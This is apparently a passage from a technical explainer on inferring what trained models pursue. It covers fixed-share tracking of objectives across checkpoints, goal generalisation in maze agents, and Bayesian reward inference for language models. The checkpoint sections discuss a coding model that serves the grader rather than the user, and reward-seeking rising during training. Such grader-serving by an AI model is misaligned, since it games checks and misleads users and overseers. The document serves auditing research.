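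Many weights may have no effect on the tasks at hand. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* extends its bound to infinitely many attributes by replacing d with an effective dimension:

effective dimension = sum over directions of σ / (σ + λ)

Here σ measures how much the observed options vary in a direction, and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, three directions with σ equal to 100, 1 and 0.01 contribute 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, so the effective dimension is about 1.5 instead of 3. The third direction adds little to the effective dimension because it hardly affects the observed choices. For the same reason, the observer may know very little about its weight, which becomes a problem if later tasks vary in that direction.

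### The cost of computing predictions

With Hedge, a long list of hypotheses takes a lot of computation even when the regret limit is small, because the observer has to work out every hypothesis's prediction on every task. A million hypotheses and 10,000 tasks require ten billion predictions, even though the regret limit is only 263.

A single prediction can also take a lot of computation, because the observer must find the action that would best serve a candidate objective. In a small gridworld, a program can work out the best move from every square in advance. Bärmann and colleagues assume access to a procedure that finds the best option under any objective. Their setting allows problems with whole-number decisions, which software often solves in practice but which can take exponentially long in the worst case.

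For a coding agent that takes hundreds of steps, finding the best plan for even one candidate objective is usually impractical. Researchers can use short tasks for which they can find the best plan, or they can approximate the plan for longer ones. An approximation changes the hypothesis's predictions, so a correct objective may lose weight because the researcher's planner was poor.

Dewasurendra's method can keep regret low and still need an impractical amount of computation. With ten attributes (d) and 1,000 rounds (T), its regret limit is about 98, but by Kitaoka's count the observer may need up to ⌈log2 T⌉ × (12T)^d weights, or about 6 × 10^41. The method is practical when the objectives lie along a single curve. Dewasurendra tested it on MovieLens film ratings, representing each user's preferences by one angle on a circle. Computation for ten users took 1.7 seconds of processor time,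 and the recommendations were better on average than those of a proper method.

A huge hypothesis space can be manageable if it has structure. The gridworld observer, for example, could count past moves instead of listing every device. Linear objectives allow a similar shortcut. Gollapudi and colleagues' first method and the one by Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues both have regret of order d log T, where d is the number of attributes and T is the number of rounds. But with ten attributes and 10,000 rounds, the first method needs an estimated 10^17 or so operations per round and the second about 1,000, not counting the one optimisation that both require.

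## Tracking an objective that changes during training

The methods so far compare hypotheses about a single trained model, but training can change what a model's behaviour is aimed at. Researchers can look for such a change by testing checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. Højmark and colleagues did this and found that reward-seeking rose across OpenAI checkpoints.

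Suppose an observer gives a coding model one task at each of 1,001 checkpoints, and the user and the grader favour different choices on every task. As before, the hypotheses "serves the user", "indifferent" and "serves the grader" assign probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to the model picking the grader's choice. The model picks the user's choice on 360 of the first 400 tasks, 100 of the next 201 and 40 of the last 400. Therefore "serves the user" fits the first group of tasks best, "indifferent" fits the second and "serves the grader" fits the third.

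The ordinary Bayesian mixture is slow to follow these changes. After 400 tasks, "serves the user" has a log loss 147 nats lower than "indifferent", or odds of e^147 to 1. The next 201 tasks only reduce this lead to 43 nats, so "serves the user" still has almost all the weight after the model has sided with neither party for 201 checkpoints. "Indifferent" overtakes it about 30 tasks into the last stage and stays ahead until the end. If the model kept siding with the grader nine times out of ten, "serves the grader" would need about 1,400 more tasks to catch up.

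The mixture's guarantee still holds, since its total log loss of 694.9 is only ln 3 more than that of "indifferent", the best single hypothesis over the whole run. But an observer who used the best hypothesis in each stage would have lost only 399.4. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, point out that the ordinary mixture never does better than the best single hypothesis and has no step for moving weight from one hypothesis to another.

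### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, added such a step. In their fixed-share algorithm, the observer first updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The observer then takes a small share α of each hypothesis's weight and divides it equally among the other N − 1 hypotheses. If v is a hypothesis's weight after Bayes' rule, then

new weight = (1 − α) × v + α × (1 − v) / (N − 1)

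With three hypotheses and α = 0.002, no weight ever falls below 0.001. Each time the model sides with the grader, the odds of "serves the grader" against "serves the user" are multiplied by 9, so four such choices in a row can overturn a lead of 1,000 to 1, however long the model had sided with the user before that.

The regret bound comes from applying the ordinary mixture's proof to a larger hypothesis space. Each hypothesis in this space is a whole sequence that names one of the original hypotheses for every task. To set the prior weights, imagine generating a sequence at random. The first hypothesis is equally likely to be any of the N. Before each later task, the sequence switches with probability α, and each of the N − 1 rivals is equally likely to come next. A sequence with m switches over T tasks then has the prior weight

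w = (1/N) × (α/(N − 1))^m × (1 − α)^(T − 1 − m)

The mixture's log loss exceeds that of any sequence by at most ln(1/w). If α equals the actual switching rate, m/(T − 1), this becomes

regret ≤ ln N + m ln(N − 1) + (T − 1) h(m/(T − 1))

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the binary entropy, in nats. The first term is the cost of not knowing which hypothesis comes first, the second is the cost of not knowing which one follows each switch, and the third is the cost of not knowing when the switches happen.

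The observer doesn't have to list all the sequences, of which the example has 3^1001. Sequences with the same hypothesis for the current task make the same prediction and have the same chance of switching next. The observer can therefore add up their weights and keep one total per hypothesis. The fixed-share update computes these totals exactly.

For the coding model, N = 3, T = 1,001 and m = 2, so the limit is

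ln 3 + 2 ln 2 + 1,000 × h(0.002) = 1.10 + 1.39 + 14.43 = 16.9 nats

With no switch and α = 0, the limit would be 1.1 nats. Most of the difference comes from not knowing when the switches happen. About six million sequences have exactly two switches, and an equal-weight mixture of those alone would have a limit of 15.6 nats, so allowing for every other number of switches adds little to fixed share's limit. The observer's total log loss is at most 416.3, compared with 694.9 for the ordinary mixture.

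The observer has to choose α in advance. Setting it to 0.002 adds 2.0 nats to the limit if the model never changes. With two switches, the limit rises from 16.9 nats to 19.7 if α is ten times too low, and to 30.5 if it is ten times too high. Koolen and de Rooij warn that the penalty for a wrong α grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The observer can instead start with a prior over α and learn its value from the data. According to *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008), this adds about half of ln T, or 3.5 nats here, plus a small constant, but the computing time grows with the square of the number of tasks.

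The best-fitting hypothesis can change between checkpoints even if training hasn't changed the model's objective. A model with an if-else mixture of goals might serve the user on one kind of task and the grader on another throughout training. If the observer tested early checkpoints on the first kind and later checkpoints on the second, the model's objective would appear to change. Testing every checkpoint on the same mix of tasks avoids this problem.

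### The switching prior

Orseau and colleagues addressed a similar problem, in which a system changes goals partway through a trajectory. Their switching prior needs no α. After step t, the observer keeps a fraction t/(t + 1) of each updated weight and redistributes the remaining 1/(t + 1) according to the original prior weights. The chance of a switch therefore falls from one half after the first step to about one in a thousand after a thousand steps.

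If the system never switches, the probabilities of staying multiply to 1/2 × 2/3 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1), so the prior adds at most ln(t + 1) to the log loss. In the coding example, where the switches come after tasks 400 and 601, regret is at most 22.6 nats. This bound is higher than the 16.9 nats for fixed share, but the observer doesn't need to know the number of tasks or switches in advance.

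Orseau and colleagues tried the switching prior on the trajectory that headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. An agent with one fixed goal predicted it badly, with a log loss of 92.1, because much of the route was wasted whichever balloon was the goal. The device mixture's log loss was 64.5. With switching, the agent mixture's was 30.3, which made the agent description e^34 times as probable as the device description. Identifying the system's goal took longer, since the same route can lead to several balloons. The observer became certain of green only after the system had passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

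Allowing switches also makes it easier to find goals where there are none. If the goal can change at every step, many aimless walks could be explained by setting it to whichever balloon lay in the direction of the next move. The prior prevents this by making each switch improbable. At step 20, a switch to one of the four goals lowers the log probability of the explanation by about ln 21 + ln 4, or 4.4 nats, while guessing a single move at random lowers it by 1.4. A switch therefore improves the explanation only if it helps to predict several later moves.

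### Inferring the reward of an agent that is still learning

Fixed share and the switching prior model every change in behaviour as a jump from one hypothesis to another. But behaviour also changes when an agent gets better at pursuing the same objective. An observer who assumed the agent was competent from the start might attribute its early errors to a different objective.

Researchers have studied this problem under different assumptions about what the observer knows. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the policy's parameters after every update and looks for a reward function that explains the updates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only the agent's situations and actions, but assumes that the agent learns slowly and that the observer knows how fast it learns. In *Accounting for Human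 Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) found some small examples in which watching a learner reveals more about their preferences than watching someone whose choices are noisy but don't improve. They also found that a wrong model of learning can lead to poor inferences.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can guarantee about its estimates of a learner's reward function. The learner repeatedly acts and receives a reward. The observer sees the actions but not the rewards, and estimates the reward function at every step. For example, the observer could be a film service and the learner a user who is still finding out which films they like. In the simplest version, the learner chooses from the same set of actions each time, and each action has a fixed reward between 0 and 1.

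The analysis covers two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may choose actions in any way, provided that its total reward after T steps is at most f(T) below what the best action would have earned. Here f(T) grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner estimates every action's reward and applies the Boltzmann rule to those estimates, with a fixed β. Its estimates improve over time, and the sum of their errors grows more slowly than T.

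Whether the observer succeeds depends on how one measures its error. The most lenient measure, the best-response distance, is the reward lost by taking the action that the observer's estimate ranks highest. A stricter measure uses the Boltzmann rule to turn the estimated and true rewards into two sets of probabilities, then compares them using the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average extra log loss from predicting with one set of probabilities when events follow the other. The strictest measure is the largest difference between an action's estimated and true rewards. In each case, the total error is the sum of the errors over all steps.

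For a no-regret learner, a very simple method does well on the best-response distance. The observer assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to every other action, so the action it ranks highest is always the one the learner has just taken. The first guess can cost at most 1. After that, the observer's loss at each step equals the learner's loss one step earlier, so

observer's total error ≤ 1 + f(T)

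For example, if f(T) is √T, the total after 10,000 steps is at most 101, or about 0.01 per step. When the situation can vary, the observer copies the learner's last action in the same situation, and the number of situations replaces the 1 in the bound.

The observer achieves this without learning anything about the other actions, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it can't always learn about them. Suppose there are three actions and the learner always takes the first. It has no regret if the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, or if all three are 1/3. The learner behaves the same way in both cases, so the observer's estimates must be the same too. The two sets of rewards are 0.82 apart (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), so any estimate is at least 0.41 from one of them. By the same reasoning, the total error after 1,000 steps must be at least 408 in one of the two cases.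 The error per step doesn't shrink, so no method can guarantee good estimates of the full reward function. The proof also rules out a guarantee for the KL divergence.

A Boltzmann learner reveals more because it keeps trying inferior actions. The observer can count how often the learner takes each action and then apply the Boltzmann rule in reverse:

estimated reward of A − estimated reward of B = (1/β) × ln(frequency of A / frequency of B)

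If β is 1 and the learner takes A in 73% of cases and B in 27%, A is worth about 1 more than B. The counts include the learner's early mistakes, but these matter less as it improves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error grows like √T, the observer's grows slightly faster, like √(T log T).

This guarantee holds only after the learner has taken every action at least once, and the observer has to know β. The bound also contains the factor 1/κ, where κ is at most the probability of the rarest action. In the earlier corridor example, a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 enters the empty corridor 0.003% of the time, so 1/κ is at least 30,000 and the bound would be useless for any realistic number of observations.

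| Error measure | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | Proved: at most 1 + f(T) | Would follow from the conjecture below |
| KL divergence | Proved impossible to guarantee | Conjectured: of order β√(number of actions × T) |
| Largest error in any reward | Proved impossible to guarantee | Proved, with the factor 1/κ |

A second conjecture extends the KL bound to situations that vary. Weaker versions of the conjectured results already follow from the proved result. For instance, if every estimated reward is within e of its true value, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best action. But these versions also contain the factor 1/κ, so it is still unknown whether an observer can do well when some actions are very rare.

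The theory is a way to infer a learner's reward from its actions, assuming that the learner pursues the reward it receives. But the developers of a trained model usually know the reward already. They want to know whether the model has learned to pursue something else that coincided with the reward in training, as the CoinRun agent did, and the theory doesn't address that question.

### Predicting goals from the training sequence

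Developers also know how they trained the model, including the order of the stages. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested whether this information is enough to predict what an agent will pursue in new environments. Developers train frontier models in several stages, some of which aim to shape the model's values. This motivated the study, but its experiments used small agents in mazes.

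Each maze was an 8 × 8 grid containing a goal object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. The agent saw the maze as an image, received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 on each step that did not reach it. An episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached the goal.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals. They then trained copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black goals, which produced 96 agents with two stages of training. Another 190 agents had training sequences in which some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward. They tested all 298 agents by putting two objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first, if any. For these tests they added a new colour and two new shapes, which gave 276 pairs of objects, and ran 100 episodes per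 pair.

Training had never required the agents to choose between two rewarding objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. The researchers used the Elo system from chess to score each object for each agent, fitting the scores to three quarters of the object pairs. For 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

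Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, while black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and agents learned less about the new one. For example, after training on red crosses, agents that already valued red developed a much weaker preference for crosses than agents without that earlier training.

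### The latent policy-gradient model

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model of how training changes an agent's values. An object's value, v, is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. The probability that the agent reaches object A before object B is

P(A) = exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1)

This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The 1 in the denominator represents a third outcome, reaching neither object, which has a value of 0.

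The values of the features depend on ten numbers, called latent variables. To predict the effect of a training sequence, a program simulates training on these ten numbers instead of the agent's 4.8 million parameters. For each stage, it repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most increases

J = p + τ h(p)

where p is the predicted probability of reaching the training goal, h is the binary entropy and τ is a constant. The second term keeps p below 1, since real agents do not always reach the goal. If there is no distractor, the adjustments stop when the goal's value is 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, which gives the goal a value of 1.43 and makes p equal to 81%. The final numbers from one stage are the starting numbers for the next.

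A simplified version, in which every feature starts at 0 and learns equally fast, reproduces the main findings. If each stage raises its goal's value to 1.4, training on blue diamonds gives blue and diamond 0.7 each. Training on red crosses afterwards gives red and cross 0.7 each and leaves the values of blue and diamond unchanged, so the old preferences persist.

If the first goal is a red diamond instead, red already has a value of 0.7 when the second stage begins. The value of a red cross then has to rise by only 0.7, split equally between red and cross. Red ends with 1.05 and cross with 0.35, half of what cross would have gained without the first stage. Reversing the stages gives cross 0.7 and diamond 0.35, so the order of training affects what the agent prefers.

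The full model also has a saliency matrix, which allows some features to be learned faster than others and training on one feature to change the value of another. The matrix's 55 entries, τ and a starting value for the latent variables make 57 fitted numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents.

The table gives the average KL divergence between the observed outcomes and the predictions, so lower numbers are better. For the last column, the researchers fitted the models only to agents with one stage of training and tested them on agents with two.

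| Method | All agents | One stage to two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy-gradient model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Version that ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Version that uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Feature values fitted directly to each agent's choices | 0.125 | – |
| Object values fitted directly to each agent's choices | 0.092 | – |

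When the researchers held out a quarter of the training sequences and predicted those, the model scored 0.153, almost the same as on all agents. The last two rows of the table are lower limits that use each agent's test results, which the other methods have to predict. The latent model covers 89% of the distance from the score for equal probabilities to the best possible score for any model that adds up feature values.

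Part of this success comes from predicting how often an agent reaches neither object. When Brown and Young considered only which of the two objects the agent preferred, the model had a loss of 0.075, compared with 0.142 for equal probabilities. The loss is still roughly halved, but the improvement is smaller, and comparing candidate objectives depends on preferences between objects.

The model also makes little use of the order of training. Ignoring the order raises the loss on all agents by only 0.002, although the researchers observed clear effects of order when goals shared a feature. They suggest that these effects account for little of the overall variation and that the model may not fully capture them. Including the order helps more when the model has to extrapolate from one stage to two.

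Adding up feature values suits objects defined by a colour and a shape, but it could fail for an objective that depends on a particular combination of features. All the agents used the same kind of network and training algorithm, and went through at most two stages of training. The strong effect of shape may be specific to image-processing networks of this type.

### From training history to prior weights

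Brown and Young predict choices, not hypothesis weights, but a researcher could use a model like theirs to set prior weights before testing an agent. Suppose an agent has trained only on red crosses, and the rival hypotheses are that it pursues crosses and that it pursues red objects. A maze with a blue cross and a red ring would distinguish them. With the fitted values, the latent model predicts that the agent will reach the cross first in 58% of episodes, the ring first in 9% and neither in 33%, so it should choose the cross in 87% of the episodes in which it reaches an object.

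The 87% is not a prior weight for "pursues crosses", because it could mean either that an agent chooses the cross in 87% of mazes, or that 87% of agents with this training always choose the cross and the rest always choose the ring. Under both interpretations, the chance that an agent chooses the cross in the first maze is 87%. If it chooses the ring there, the chance that it chooses the cross in the next maze is still 87% under the first interpretation, but zero under the second. To find suitable weights, a researcher could train many agents through the same sequence with different random seeds and count how many agents each hypothesis predicts best. Brown and Young used one seed per agent, so their results do not show how much agents with identical training differ.

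Better prior weights make little difference to the regret bound. Raising the best hypothesis's weight from one third to 0.8 lowers the bound only from 1.10 to 0.22 nats. Better weights matter much more if the available tests can't separate two hypotheses.

An observer can also use the training history to predict when a switch is likely. Suppose the coding model's objective changed only at the two boundaries between training stages, and the observer assigned a probability of one half to a switch at each boundary and zero elsewhere. The limit on regret would fall from 16.9 nats to ln 3 + 4 ln 2, or 3.9 nats. This approach would fail badly if the objective changed in the middle of a stage, but the observer can protect against that by giving half the prior weight to ordinary fixed share. The limit would then be 4.6 nats if the changes came at the boundaries and 17.6 if they came elsewhere.

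Setting prior weights this way would be much harder for a language model. Brown and Young could list every relevant feature in advance and train hundreds of agents with little compute. For hypotheses such as reward-seeking or scheming, nobody has a comparable list of features. Researchers would also need many language models with different training histories and a separate way to establish what each one optimises.

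## Inferring a language model's reward function from its outputs

Brown and Young used agents' training history to predict what the agents would pursue. Other researchers work in the opposite direction, inferring a language model's reward function from the text it writes. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which produces a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. Every possible setting of the reward function's parameters is a hypothesis, so the prior weights become a continuous distribution.

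Bou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make existing language models' output less toxic, with a toxicity classifier computing the reward. They therefore knew the correct reward before trying to recover it by comparing each tuned model with its untuned version.

### From pairs of outputs to a distribution over rewards

The tuned and untuned models each continue the same prompt by about 20 tokens, which are short pieces of text. The tuned model's continuation is o⁺ and the untuned model's is o⁻. The method treats o⁺ as the preferred text in every pair, even if o⁻ is less toxic.

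A frozen language model turns each continuation o into a list of d numbers, its features φ(o), by averaging the model's internal activity over the text. The reward is a weighted sum of these features:

R(o) = θ₁φ₁(o) + … + θ_d φ_d(o)

The decision rule is the Bradley-Terry model, the two-option form of the Boltzmann rule, with a constant α in place of β:

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × [R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)]))

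In the prior, each weight θ independently follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and the same variance. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the N pairs:

p(θ | pairs) ∝ p(θ) × P(pair 1) × … × P(pair N)

This posterior has no simple formula, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with another Gaussian, which gives each weight its own mean and variance but ignores correlations between weights. A program adjusts the means and variances over 3,000 steps to maximise

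(average log likelihood of the pairs) − (KL divergence of the approximation from the prior)

where the average is over weights drawn from the approximation. This is called variational inference.

Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five equal rounds of 3,000 steps each, and the approximate posterior from each round becomes the prior for the next. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which for this approximation is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. A lower value means a narrower posterior. They interpret a steady fall in this value over the rounds as evidence that the data are identifying the reward.

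### Results on detoxification and helpfulness

Bou and colleagues tested seven models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. For two of them, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, they also ran a second task, which replaced the toxicity classifier with an existing model of helpfulness. The table gives the results for these two models. AUROC is the probability that the inferred reward scores a random good text above a random bad one.

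| Measure | Detoxification, 1B | Detoxification, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| AUROC on single texts | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the inferred reward scored the tuned model's text higher, and guessing would give 0.5. The reward therefore contains information about how the two models differ, though a larger model barely improved accuracy on helpfulness.

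That difference may include more than toxicity. Before tuning, about 12% to 26% of the models' continuations of high-risk prompts were toxic. A reward that depended only on whether a text was toxic could separate at most about 26% of such pairs. If it got half of the rest right by chance, its accuracy would be at most about 63%. Any accuracy above that could come from finer differences in the classifier's score, or from other changes that tuning made to the model's writing.

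The reported calibration is harder to interpret because the smaller model's accuracy and pairwise Brier score on detoxification can't come from the same probabilities. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, is 0.053. But each wrongly ranked pair has a squared error of at least 0.25, so an accuracy of 0.752 implies a score of at least 0.062. Bou and colleagues adjust probabilities with Platt scaling, which may explain the mismatch.

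### The earlier point estimates

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group at Imperial College London, produced a single reward function, also linear in a language model's internal features. The researchers fitted it by maximising the gap between the scores of non-toxic and toxic texts, with an extra penalty for ranking a pair the wrong way round. The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and 88.52% for one with 410 million.

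These figures can't be compared with Bou and colleagues' pairwise accuracy, because the task was to classify single sentences from a public collection of comments. The program also learned from labelled comments in that collection. High accuracy is therefore partly evidence that a simple model can learn people's toxicity labels, which is easier than recovering an objective from a tuned model's behaviour. According to an error analysis in the appendix, the smaller model's reward recognised only half of the toxic test sentences, which would put its accuracy near 75%.

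Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 passes of training. Eight of these functions classified sentences about equally well but scored them differently. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. A reward function that classifies well can still fail to reflect an obvious change in the text. When the researchers removed an insult from the end of one comment, the original reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13, while the reward inferred from the smaller model rose only from 1.37 to 1.39.

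Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety of rewards as a strength, because a developer can choose the one that suits the task. It is a problem for an auditor, whose choice would reflect their own preferences rather than the model's objective. A posterior over reward functions at least shows that many remain possible, if its width is accurate.

### Why the posterior narrows

Bou and colleagues' main evidence for identification comes from comparing one round of inference with five sequential rounds on Llama-3.2-1B. The log-determinant was −196 with one round and −897 with five. Pairwise accuracy was slightly lower with five rounds (0.752 against 0.760), but AUROC on single texts was higher (0.832 against 0.795).

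The fall in the log-determinant is large because it adds up changes in many weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 features. If the reward has one weight for each, a fall of 701 means that the typical weight's standard deviation shrank by only about 16% over five rounds. The number of weights also affects the comparison between models. Llama-3.1-8B has the lower total, but it has 4,096 features, so its average per weight is −0.31, compared with −0.44 for the smaller model. If both started from the same prior, the larger model's weights were estimated less precisely on average.

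Splitting the data into rounds can't make an exact posterior narrower. For two batches of pairs, D₁ and D₂,

p(θ | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₂ | θ) × [p(D₁ | θ) × p(θ)]

The expression in brackets is the posterior after the first batch, up to a constant. Using it as the prior for the second batch gives the same result as processing both batches at once, so updating in two steps cannot explain the gap between −196 and −897.

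One possibility is that the single round used fewer pairs. The paper doesn't give the number, and if the single round used only the first fifth of the data, the later posterior would be narrower simply because it included more evidence. Another is optimisation, since five rounds had 15,000 steps in total and the single round had 3,000. If 3,000 steps were too few, the single round's variances would still partly reflect their starting values. The Gaussian approximation may also contribute. At its best fit, each weight's variance satisfies

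1/(new variance) = 1/(old variance) + α² × sum over pairs of [(feature difference)² × average of P(1 − P)]

where P is the probability that the reward gives to the preferred text. P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so uncertain predictions in early rounds can narrow the posterior more than the same pairs would in a single batch. Running one batch on all the pairs for 15,000 steps would show how much of the gap remains when the data and the number of steps are equal.

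A more basic problem is that nothing on the right-hand side of the same formula can be negative, so a fully optimised posterior never widens from one round to the next, whatever the pairs contain. Bou and colleagues suggest that widening would signal conflicting evidence or an unsuitable reward function, but with this approximation only imperfect optimisation could cause it.

### Narrowing around a wrong answer

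Suppose a tuned model has learned to write answers of exactly 100 words. The untuned model writes 50 words three quarters of the time and 150 words otherwise. An observer assumes that reward is linear in length, measures length in units of 50 words, and sets both the prior variance and α to 1.

The tuned model's answer is longer by one unit in 75% of pairs and shorter by one unit in 25%. The best-fitting linear reward gives length a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1, because the Bradley-Terry model then gives the longer answer a probability of 75%. The weight's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.073 after 1,000 pairs and to 0.023 after 10,000. The observer becomes almost certain that longer is better, and the inferred reward ranks 75% of pairs correctly. But the model actually favours a middle length, which a linear reward can't represent, so more data of this kind wouldn't correct the mistake.

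Contradictory data would narrow the posterior even faster. If we picked the preferred answer in each pair by coin toss, the weight would settle near 0, and its posterior standard deviation after 1,000 pairs would be 0.063 instead of 0.073.

Ignoring correlations between weights makes the posterior look narrower still. Suppose the observer adds the number of sentences as a second feature, and it always rises and falls exactly with length. The pairs then determine the sum of the two weights but not how it divides between them. After 1,000 pairs, each weight still has a standard deviation of about 0.71 in the exact posterior, but the approximation gives 0.073, which wrongly suggests that the data determine both weights. Features of a language model's outputs are often correlated, so the approximation can hide the ambiguity that the method is meant to measure.

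*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence that narrowing the set of acceptable reward functions can lead away from the true one. The method puts extra weight on pairs of outputs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or barely separates, and requires a larger gap between their scores. A theorem in the paper shows that these stricter requirements leave fewer acceptable reward functions. The paper concludes that the distance to the true reward can't increase, but that follows only if the requirements never exclude the true reward.

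The experiments with Pythia-410M compared each inferred reward with the known one, using a distance that ignores differences in scale and average level.

| Method | AUROC | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Standard, maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, maximum margin, with toxicity labels | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware, maximum entropy, with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
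| Failure-aware, maximum margin, without labels | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware, maximum entropy, without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The method in the last row classified best, but its inferred reward was further from the true reward than that of either standard method. Extra weight on difficult pairs brought the inferred reward closer to the true reward only when toxicity labels helped to identify those pairs. An auditor who doesn't know the training reward would have no such labels, and would probably choose the last method because it classifies best.

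### What the uncertainty can detect

The posterior's variances can help detect outputs affected by irrelevant keywords in the prompt. When Bou and colleagues inserted such keywords into some prompts, the uncertainty of the inferred reward distinguished the affected outputs with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the average inferred reward and 0.56 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier.

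They also found a correlation of 0.989 between the reward's variance and a text's distance from the training data. Much of this follows from the formula, because with independent weights

variance of R(o) = sum over features of (variance of the weight) × φ_i(o)²

The researchers rescaled the features so that the average text is at 0. If the weights have similar variances, the variance of a text's inferred reward is roughly proportional to the text's squared distance from the average text. A high variance is therefore a good warning that a text is unusual and that its inferred reward may be unreliable. The variance would correlate highly with distance from the average text even if the inferred reward were wrong everywhere.

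### Training a new model on the inferred reward

The strongest test in these papers is to retrain the untuned model on the inferred reward. This test is harder to pass than ranking pairs because reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring text, including text that neither original model would write. In the length example, a model trained on the inferred reward would write longer and longer answers, even though the reward ranked most pairs correctly.

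Bou and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with the reward from each of the five rounds. With the first round's reward, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote coherent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier. They conclude that the posterior has to narrow before the reward is safe to use. But the training used only the average weights, not their variances, so a narrower posterior couldn't have helped directly. The later rounds also had more pairs and more optimisation steps, which would improve the averages.

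The test also works only if the original training had a clear effect. Joselowitz and colleagues found that training the 410-million-parameter Pythia on the true reward only lowered its rate of toxic continuations from 23.65% to 22.16%. Training on the inferred reward gave 22.29%, but a reward that had very little effect could have come almost as close. The smaller Pythia is more informative, because the true reward lowered its rate from 12.38% to 6.71% and the inferred reward lowered it to 6.15%.

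### A reward for the difference between two models

The training method helps to explain what these rewards represent. Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the untuned model. *The Alignment Auditor* uses such a penalty. With a penalty of strength λ, the best possible policy has the form given in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026):

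P_tuned(o) ∝ P_untuned(o) × exp(R(o)/λ)

Rearranging gives

R(o) = λ × ln[P_tuned(o) / P_untuned(o)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

If tuning has reached this optimum, the ratio of the two models' probabilities determines the training reward for any given prompt, except for its scale and a constant offset.

The Bradley-Terry model estimates the same ratio. Suppose someone sees two continuations of a prompt, one from each model, without knowing which is which. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first came from the tuned model is the Bradley-Terry formula with ln[P_tuned(o)/P_untuned(o)] in place of αR(o). With enough pairs and a flexible enough reward function, the inferred reward therefore approaches this log ratio, whatever caused the models to differ.

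A side effect of tuning, such as shorter sentences, raises the inferred reward just as an intended effect does. The method can't find a goal that influences both models equally, because such a goal has no effect on the ratio.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the log ratio more directly. A neural network, which need not be linear in fixed features, learns to pick out the tuned model's response from a set that also contains four responses from the untuned model. Beigi and colleagues tested it on versions of Llama-2-7B they had tuned with five known reward models. The inferred rewards agreed with the true ones on 83.8% to 87.8% of pairwise preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, new models trained on the inferred rewards won 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons against the original tuned models. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

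Reproducing the tuned model's behaviour doesn't require an explicit account of what the model optimises, so this success doesn't identify an objective. In the same paper, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on the pairs without fitting a separate reward function, won 49.6% of comparisons, against 48.1% for *IR³*. Beigi and colleagues say their method need only recover a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact training reward.

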